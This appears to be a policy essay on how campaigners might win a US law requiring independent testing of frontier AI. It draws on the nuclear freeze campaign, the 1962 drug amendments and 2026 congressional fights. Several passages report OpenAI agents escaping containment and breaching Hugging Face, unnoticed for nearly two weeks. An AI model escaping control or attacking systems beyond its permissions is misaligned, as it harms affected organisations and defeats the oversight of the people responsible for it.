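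The nuclear freeze campaign began in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts, where Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other activists put the proposal on the ballot. Reagan carried these districts, but 59% of their voters approved the freeze. Activists elsewhere organised similar votes, which eventually covered about a third of the American electorate, and the freeze passed almost everywhere. On 12 June 1982, supporters filled New York's Central Park. The Nation estimates the crowd at 1 million, while the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* puts it at about 750,000. The campaign also drew Catholic bishops, labour unions, retired admirals and people who mainly wanted a balanced budget. In 1983, polls found about 72% in favour of the freeze and 20% against.

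The Reagan administration took the nuclear freeze movement seriously. According to The Nation, the president's communications director said many people saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's defence plans. Reagan sounded friendlier in public. In April 1982 he said on national radio that a nuclear war must never be fought, and told protesters "I'm with you". Months later he began claiming the movement was a Soviet plot, although the FBI and the CIA found no evidence of one.

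In 1983 the House passed a nonbinding nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Every major Democratic candidate in the 1984 presidential election endorsed a freeze, including the nominee, Walter Mondale, who lost 49 states to Reagan. Kehler came to regret the alliance with politicians who had signed up only to show their dislike of Reagan. The freeze had begun as a bipartisan issue but became a partisan one, and the movement faded without winning a freeze.

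Defenders of the nuclear freeze campaign say it later won far more than a freeze. In 1983, Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans later saw. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and days later he talked of proposing to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. At Reykjavik in 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to start doing so. The two countries eventually cut their arsenals by more than 80%. The historian Henry Maar credits both leaders but argues that public pressure made the peace of the late 1980s possible.

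The argument is fairly convincing for the change in Reagan's tone, which came as support for the freeze was surging and his advisers were privately alarmed. It is weaker for the treaties, because by the time of Reykjavik the movement was past its peak and the Soviet Union had a new leader willing to make large concessions. In *Efficacy of AI activism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one researcher roughly estimates the movement's influence at 20–40% for Reagan's shift and 5–15% for the later treaties, though nobody can measure such influence precisely.

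Some critics think the nuclear freeze did not deserve to succeed. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

The nuclear freeze campaign is a poor model for winning a testing law, even if its defenders are right about its effect on arms treaties. Presidents negotiate those treaties, so a movement can change the outcome by changing a president's mind. But both houses of Congress have to pass the specific text of an audit requirement, and a president who has become more worried about AI can't make that happen alone.

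### Campaigns to freeze or pause AI

Irreplaceable, the group behind October's walkout, models itself on the nuclear freeze movement. It launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. In the week of 30 November it began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good legislation.

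Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week to cover about a dozen campuses each, and planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Protos, which is hostile to the campaign, notes that the group names no donors and shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It also quotes a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, meaning that it only pretends to be grassroots. Paying organisers doesn't make the campaign's supporters insincere, but keeping donors secret makes the charge harder to answer.

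Irreplaceable tells its supporters that a million people filled Central Park and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". This account leaves out the symbolic resolution and the defeat of 1984, and the group may be repeating the mistake Kehler regretted. Most of its 18 partners in the walkout were progressive organisations, including the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. In 2028 it plans to press every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". A candidate could do so without supporting any particular law.

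PauseAI works on a much smaller budget. Its British branch, which protested at Google DeepMind in 2025, costs about £100,000 a year to run and had secured funding only until the end of June 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months, but such growth is much easier to achieve from a few dozen people than from a few thousand. PauseAI wants development of the most dangerous systems to stop until their builders can prove their case "to independent evaluators".

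Other groups spend money persuading the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on getting elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that some campaigners, including ControlAI, have now turned to social media videos. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, thinks there is a "massive awareness gap" among the public. In February, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to the institute's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026), several of these states were considering laws on safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare. The campaign could help any of these laws pass without making mandatory external testing more likely.

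### Briefings, letters and resignations

A technical clause is easier to explain in a meeting than on a placard. Campaigners who brief legislators can explain how an evaluation differs from an audit, hand over draft wording and answer a company's objections the same week. Encode, a group founded by young activists, and the Secure AI Project, a policy nonprofit that also had a part in the Illinois audit law, sponsored California's SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that backs it and often helps to draft it. The two groups' work produced a law, but it requires only disclosure.

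A legislator can agree with everything in a private briefing and then do nothing. In Britain, ControlAI therefore asks the parliamentarians it briefs to support a public call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 had done so by December 2025. Their names are on record, so constituents can hold them to it, but a general call for binding rules leaves open whether anyone outside the company developing a system would test it.

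Campaigners' clearest victory in Congress was the defeat of a 2025 proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran a grassroots campaign against it, and it failed by 99 votes to 1 after a public outcry, according to the AI Now Institute. Many other groups also opposed the proposal, so its defeat can't be credited to any single campaign. The vote left room for the Illinois audit law, but senators could vote that way without agreeing on any safety rule.

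Open letters from experts and celebrities take little effort and get attention. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* recounts that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause drew more than 30,000 signatures, including that of Elon Musk, who later founded his own AI laboratory. In October 2025, Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Trump's former aide Steve Bannon signed a call to ban research towards superintelligence, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). In March 2026, Bannon also joined teachers' and actors' unions in a declaration of 34 principles. Such broad support can reassure legislators that they won't lose their own party's voters over the issue. But a legislator can also pick an easy principle, such as labelling AI-generated content, and ignore the rest.

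Letters are more persuasive when the signatories have something to lose. In July 2026, staff from several rival AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that such agreement among bitter rivals was striking. But the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

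Employees can go further and resign in public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026, saying the laboratories were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Within days, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised independent auditors permanent access to the company's systems, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within an hour. Trump had signed the White House accord on outside auditors by the end of the month.

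No other tactic got such a quick response, but Coxon wasn't solely responsible for it. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, attributes the public's growing fear to a series of hacks by rogue OpenAI agents as well as to warnings from former employees. The resulting promises were also voluntary. An insider with evidence of a specific failure, such as a skipped safety test, would probably help the case for a testing law more than one with a general warning, because legislators could see what an outside tester would have caught.

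### Election spending

Both sides of the argument over AI rules have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a network of political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections. It wants light federal rules instead of varied state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. An offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements on legislation and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules, through one PAC that backs Republicans, one that backs Democrats and one that backs both.

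Reports differ on how much of Public First's money comes from Anthropic. Scripps News's *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says half of the $80 million the group had raised came from the company. But Axios's *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, which would be a quarter. Axios's figure comes from a source familiar with the donations and seems more reliable. Either way, one of the main funders of the campaign for stricter rules is a company that a testing law would cover. This helps opponents who say such rules protect the leading laboratories.

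NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals for the 2026 midterms:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| Primary of Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

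Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so the win counts don't show which side spent more effectively. The Bores race is more informative because both sides fought hard over it. Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat even though Public First spent almost twice as much as its opponents.

That defeat was a warning to other legislators, but it also hurt the winners. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. The network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, later said he would not give again. Its money also did not reliably buy agreement. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

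Money is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block a bill with 41 senators, while supporters also need a House majority and a president who won't veto it. The Democrats' victory in November makes the House majority easier to win but does not remove the other obstacles.

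### What the polls measure

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI and want rules for it. In September 2025, 80% of US adults told Gallup that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). A year later, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. More than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails, and two-thirds of voters in November's exit poll expected AI to do more harm than good.

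None of these questions was about outside testing. A voter who wants stricter guardrails might be thinking of independent evaluators, government inspectors or age limits on chatbots. A campaigner who tells a senator that 80% of the public supports mandatory audits is therefore misreporting Gallup's poll. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, also found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. That is awkward for campaigners, because the Illinois audit covers only catastrophic risk.

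A more useful poll would describe the duty and its drawbacks. It could ask whether the law should make a company pay an outside body to test each new model, even if that delayed the release by a month. It could then ask whether people would still agree if the tester worked for the government, or if the company chose the tester.

Supporting a policy is also different from treating it as a priority. In December 1983, days after *The Day After* aired, 24% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most important problem. That made it the most common answer, and the share was nearly four times as high as in July. Eleven months later, voters re-elected Reagan, who had opposed the nuclear freeze.

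### When pressure is visible but not effective

Campaigns tend to publish the numbers that are easiest to collect. QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI over military uses of AI, told The New Arab in *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) that its posts had drawn more than 200 million views in five weeks. It also claims over 4 million signatures and 700,000 pledges to cancel subscriptions in February alone. These figures don't measure whether any legislator changed position. A campaign for outside testing would learn more by counting the legislators who have backed its clause in writing and comparing each new draft of the bill with the last.

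An opponent's friendly words can be a sign of growing pressure or a way to relieve it. Reagan told protesters he was with them while his administration fought the freeze. Trump, who had called fears of AI doom "a hoax", endorsed outside auditors in a document with no legal weight. Both campaigns had clearly got the president's attention. They could tell whether they had got more by asking what would happen to a company or government that ignored the promise.

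Easy endorsements are another warning sign. If politicians from every side support a demand and no company fights it, it probably won't require much of anyone. TechNet's objections to the Illinois audit showed that the industry expected the clause to matter. Open opposition like this is less worrying for campaigners than a company that praises the bill in public while its lobbyists try to change its definitions.

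Other people may also redirect the pressure to their own ends. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes PauseAI's mission as building enough political will for a robust pause. A commenter on the essay replied that more skilled political actors tend to seize political will that nobody firmly controls. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to protect the public from the railways and which the railways may have ended up using to suppress competition. Pressure over AI could be diverted in a more ordinary way. Forty-three cities voted in November to restrict data centres, and a member of Congress could answer that anger with a bill on electricity prices, without requiring anyone to test a model.

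## Acting when a disaster or an election makes a law possible

Campaigners can press for a safety law for years without result and then see one pass within months. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

### Policy windows and focusing events

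Kingdon thought a new law needs three things, which usually develop separately. People must see a problem they think the government should fix. Specialists must have a workable proposal, which they often spend years refining while few others pay attention. The public mood and the people in office must also be favourable. A policy window is the short period when all three can come together. An accident or an election usually opens it, and it closes when attention moves on or politicians feel they have done enough.

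Advocates often choose a measure first, then wait for an event that makes it look like the solution. Some opportunities to pass a law are predictable, such as the start of a new Congress or the expiry of an old law, so a campaign can plan for them.

Kingdon's account is better at explaining laws that passed than at predicting new ones. If a bill fails, someone can always say afterwards that the three parts didn't meet. The theory is more useful to a campaign that decides in advance which part is missing and what evidence would prove that judgment wrong.

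In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, used the term "focusing event" for something sudden, fairly rare and harmful that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that Congress's response depended on more than the damage. An organised group of scientists and engineers wanted buildings to be safer in earthquakes, and in 1977 Congress created a federal programme to reduce earthquake risk. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief money after them.

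The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after arguing about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s. By contrast, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant mostly gave two hostile camps something new to argue about.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often disasters lead to no law, partly because people forget the ones that changed nothing. The best numbers come from research on mass shootings. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020) that US state legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. They found no significant increase in laws that tightened gun rules, but where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened the rules rose by 75%. A rush of new bills after an AI incident is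 therefore weak evidence that a testing law is coming, and any law that does pass may loosen regulation instead.

### The 1962 drug amendments

In December 1959, Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on the price of medicines. His subcommittee estimated that the drug company Schering charged pharmacists about 18 cents for an arthritis tablet that cost 1.6 cents to produce. Kefauver blamed patents for the high prices, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill that would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years.

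The bill also contained a clause that had little to do with prices, requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked. A 1938 law required them to show only that it was safe, and allowed the drug to go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, though the agency could extend that period.

Drug companies fought the bill, and the American Medical Association opposed the clause on effectiveness. Senators removed the patent licensing provision. In June 1962, Kennedy administration officials met aides to Kefauver's opponents without telling him and agreed on a weaker text, as the journalist Richard Harris recounts in *The Real Voice* (1964). Kefauver denounced the deal on the Senate floor, but he had lost control of the bill he had worked on for two and a half years.

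The thalidomide disaster rescued Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill. A West German company had sold thalidomide as a sedative since 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, and the company withdrew it in November 1961. An American firm, William S. Merrell, had applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the safety data were poor and kept returning it as incomplete, which prevented automatic approval. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

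Few Americans knew any of this until 15 July, when the Washington Post published a front-page story about Kelsey by Morton Mintz, whom Kefauver's staff had tipped off. It then came out that Merrell had sent more than two million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, and that many patients did not know the drug was experimental. President Kennedy asked for a stronger bill. The Senate passed one in August by 78 votes to 0, and Kennedy signed the final version on 10 October, 87 days after Mintz's story.

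The law required companies to prove effectiveness with "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and to report side effects. Doctors running trials generally had to get patients' consent. The FDA gained control over advertisements for prescription drugs and had to inspect drug factories at least every two years. Companies still ran their own trials, so the law did not create outside testing. But new drugs could no longer reach the market by default and needed the FDA's approval first. The American AI Security Act would let AI models reach the market by default if the government's review ran late.

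Kefauver did not get patent licensing, the part of the bill meant to lower prices. The clause that survived, which required proof of effectiveness, was poorly suited to preventing another thalidomide. The drug worked well as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness would not have stopped it, and the FDA had already kept it off the market under the old law. Only the rules on trials dealt with what Merrell had done. Congress required proof of effectiveness largely because the clause was already written when the public demanded action on drugs.

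Nobody could have held the hearings, written the definitions and argued with the industry in 87 days. Supporters of the 1938 law also had a bill before Congress from 1933, but it passed only after a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937.

### The White House in spring and summer 2026

In March 2026, the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Then in April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

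By early May, officials were discussing government review of models before release. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) reports that two former White House advisers, one under Trump and one under Biden, had just jointly called on Congress to require third-party audits.

The White House and the companies then argued about how long a review should last. One draft order allowed for 90 days, while some companies preferred about 14, according to Hadas Gold's *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday* (2026). Trump was due to sign on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

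On 2 June, the president signed the order for voluntary reviews of up to 30 days, without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design the framework and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it would cover, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

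Officials met technology companies about the framework on 4 August and planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). Officials finalised the framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Campaigners who had wanted government testing therefore could not tell what the tests covered. More than two dozen advocates asked to see the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for a copy.

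### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trade unions and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the draft because it would have overridden state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

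The draft was also too broad to move quickly. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), so its drafters split it up. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and education cleared the House Science Committee in July. Obernolte introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and that bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

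The new bill replaced the single threshold with three tiers. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None, but the report must state how far the developer used outsiders |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework |
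| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Also give a licensed verifier access to staff, records and systems | Continuing assessment of whether safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The change helped some companies and hurt others. A developer that earned $1 billion a year and spent as much on AI would have needed two audits a year by a licensed auditor under the June draft. Under the July bill, it would need one a year, by an auditor without a federal licence. The June draft would not have covered a laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million, while the July bill would require it to have an audit.

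The top tier also covers models that a company uses only internally. This matters because the agents that escaped at OpenAI in July were running inside the company. The U.S. House text would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to legislate again if small laboratories became dangerous.

Even if the bill had passed quickly, it would have taken effect slowly. If Trump had signed it on 1 January 2027, large developers would have had until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin, to hire their first auditor. Very large developers would have had a year from the day the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. The licensing rules alone could have taken until the end of June 2027, so their deadline might not have come until mid-2028 or later.

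Other legislators used the window differently. In June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was negotiating with the White House on a package that would override state AI laws and protect children online, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was reportedly considering a committee vote on AI bills for 29 July. He would probably need the administration's approval first, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

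### September 2026

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, but Congress was slow to react. The breach lacked much of what made thalidomide an effective focusing event. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its agents' escape, and newspapers could not photograph the damage. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later planned a Senate investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, as LaCasse describes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

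Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September got a faster response. On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now". CBS News reported that OpenAI also told lawmakers it supported the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments, though the company did not endorse the whole bill. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his call to slow down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

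Cruz was already writing a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Sources told Semafor that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within a week (Ashley Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

But on 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House was about to recess until after the election.

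A few senators tried to pass bills anyway. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. They argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate to pass a "kill switch" bill without a vote. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill was certainly impossible before the election and probably also in the weeks after it (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

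By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that their talks had stalled. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). That day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have required access to models 45 days before their release. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Trump and the technology companies signed their voluntary accord the same day.

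California acted while Congress was stuck. LaCasse reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405, which requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. As LaCasse describes them, the laws place duties mainly on the agency and auditors. They help to supply testers but do not clearly require developers to hire them.

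### The election and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of rogue agents could have given the same answer.

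The new majority can hold hearings and choose which bills get a vote, but it cannot pass a testing law alone. It would need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Even if no Democrat defected, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, assuming every member voted.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that included federal standards and continuous testing by the government and third parties. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the framework had no legislative text and left penalties for later. In the House, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte.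 Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Some members of Congress want a special committee to combine this work. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, whose priorities include "robust third-party evaluation requirements", proposed one in November. Other senior Democrats were noncommittal, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a similar plan to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A special committee could write one coherent bill, but a fight over who sits on it could take up the first months of the new Congress, when attention is highest.

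### Why no federal law passed by December

The calendar is the simplest explanation for the lack of a law in October, but it is a much weaker explanation for the lack of an agreed bill two months later. Most of the September events happened within a week or two of the House's departure, so leaders had little time to write a complicated law. But Congress passed the drug amendments less than five weeks before the midterm elections of 1962, whereas in 2026 the leaders of the House chose to leave for six weeks. The Senate also found time for measures it agreed on, passing two other Warner bills in the week Cruz blocked the one on AI. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December, but on 4 December the Associated Press was still reporting no clear consensus on what a final AI law should contain.

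Trump's opposition clearly mattered. Johnson took a similar position, and Republicans had little reason to vote for something their own president had called unnecessary just before an election. Yet no testing law reached Trump for him to veto. His position had also shifted more than his posts suggest. In March he told Congress to create no new regulator, but in September he endorsed outside auditors. Cruz and Thune were negotiating a safety bill before Trump called the danger a hoax, and two weeks after he did, Cruz said he still wanted one.

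The senators blamed disagreement over content. Cruz spoke of legislation against biological and nuclear threats, which is much narrower than Cantwell's continuous testing. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that Cruz chaired, was not part of the talks. Members also disagreed about overriding state laws, and still did in December, after the election. Disagreement over content is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it is hard to separate from Trump's opposition because Republicans may have held out for terms he would sign.

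A lack of pressure seems the least likely explanation. Voters were worried, former insiders were giving warnings, and the largest developers were asking for rules. But most of this pressure was for action on AI in general, and few senators would have expected to lose votes by ignoring the audit clause.

The Illinois legislature passed a yearly audit requirement before the July breach and the September resignations, when the public had less reason to be alarmed. It could build on a template that California and New York had already used, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. This suggests that an agreed text can matter more than a frightening event. The comparison with a federal law is imperfect, because Illinois didn't have to settle whether to override other states' laws and the bill's supporters didn't need Trump's signature.

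The new Congress will be a better test, because the election has removed some of the obstacles and left others in place.

| Main obstacle | What would support this explanation in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Calendar | A bill close to the 2026 drafts passes soon after committees start work |
| President | Republicans who helped to write a bill abandon it after Trump attacks it, or he vetoes it |
| Content | Rival bills stay stuck even after Trump says he would sign a testing law |
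| Pressure | Members agree on a text, but leaders don't schedule a vote until constituents ask for that clause |

Private negotiating drafts would help too. If the two sides were moving closer to agreement before 14 September and further apart after Trump's posts, his opposition probably did more damage than the published record shows. If they were stuck on the same clauses throughout, the content of those clauses was the problem.

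### What to prepare before a window opens

A campaign needs a complete bill before the disaster or election. If it has only a set of principles, it will have to settle the hardest arguments in the busiest weeks. Cantwell's October framework would have required independent audits, but it was not a bill that senators could vote on. The FRONTIER Act had definitions, deadlines and penalties by July, so OpenAI could endorse a specific provision and critics could ask for specific changes.

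The bill also needs a short route through Congress. The June draft would have fallen under as many as eight committees, any of which could have delayed it. Campaigners can prepare a version that covers only testing and falls under one committee. They can also prepare one to attach to a bill that Congress passes every year, such as the defence authorisation bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to that bill.

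Allies should agree in advance on what they would give up, or they may end up debating it in public while a senator waits for an answer. Kefauver's bill lost its patent licensing provisions and kept its requirement to prove effectiveness, but nobody had planned that trade. A testing campaign might accept a later start date or a higher revenue threshold, since a future Congress can change either fairly easily. Giving up the auditor's access to records would be much riskier, because without it the audit could become a formality.

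Campaigners also have to explain how their clause would have helped with the event in the news, which was difficult after the Hugging Face breach. A yearly audit might have found that OpenAI was ignoring its own rules on containing agents, but not that the rules were inadequate. An outside evaluation of the safeguards around internal models would have been more relevant. A campaign can prepare this explanation for several likely accidents beforehand, and admit when a different measure would help more.

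Opponents can prepare as well. With her package, Blackburn was ready to use public worry about children to override state AI laws, including some that campaigners for testing wanted to keep. If a campaign doesn't have its own bill ready, a disaster or an election may help pass someone else's.

A chance to pass a law is probably being wasted when announcements multiply but the legislation doesn't advance. After the September warnings, members of Congress founded caucuses, wrote letters and published frameworks. These can be useful, and a new caucus might later supply the votes, but a scheduled committee vote on the testing clause is a more reliable sign of progress.

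### The risk of a hasty law

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is a well-known warning against legislating in haste. After a series of attacks, the government took the bill through the House of Commons in a single day. The Act restricted dogs by type, so courts spent years deciding whether particular dogs counted as pit bulls, while equally aggressive dogs of other types fell outside those restrictions. It also forced courts to have many dogs killed that had hurt nobody, until Parliament gave judges more discretion in 1997. A frontier AI law that selects models by computing power could similarly cover a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one.

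Haste also led to a flaw in the 1962 drug law, although most of the law had been years in preparation. The rule that patients must consent to trials was a late addition, and it let doctors skip consent when they thought getting it was not feasible or not in the patient's interest. This exception could cover many of the cases that had caused the scandal, and the FDA had to narrow it by regulation in 1966.

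Some economists think that even the well-prepared part of the 1962 law did harm. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement to prove effectiveness had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. His critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the law couldn't have caused the whole decline. But he was right to count the useful drugs that patients never got, a harm that is easy to ignore just after a disaster.

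Legislators can limit the damage by passing only the parts they understand, such as a yearly compliance audit, and leaving the rest for later. They can also set an expiry date. The June draft's audit rules would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, which would have forced Congress to reconsider them. The expiry date would also have given developers a reason to do the minimum and wait, since their lobbyists would only have had to prevent a renewal vote.

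## Answering a voluntary offer

When a law starts to look possible, the companies it would cover often offer to do part of what it would require. These offers tend to come while public attention is high, so campaigners have to respond when their own bill has its best chance of passing. Accepting gets them some of what they want immediately but may lose them the law, while refusing may leave them with neither.

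### Why companies make offers

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain these offers by the effort that campaigning takes. People who want a law have to organise, learn the details and lobby, and they will only do so if the law would improve matters enough to justify the work. A company can therefore prevent a law by making part of the improvement itself, which leaves less for a campaign to gain.

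Suppose a law would make a factory cut its pollution by 100 tonnes a year, and its neighbours think a campaign for the law is worth the effort only if it would remove at least 30 tonnes. If the factory voluntarily cuts 71 tonnes, the law would remove only 29 more, so the neighbours don't campaign. They breathe cleaner air, and the company avoids inspections and the last 29 tonnes of cuts. If the neighbours were better organised and willing to campaign for a cut of 10 tonnes, the company would have to cut more than 90 to prevent a campaign.

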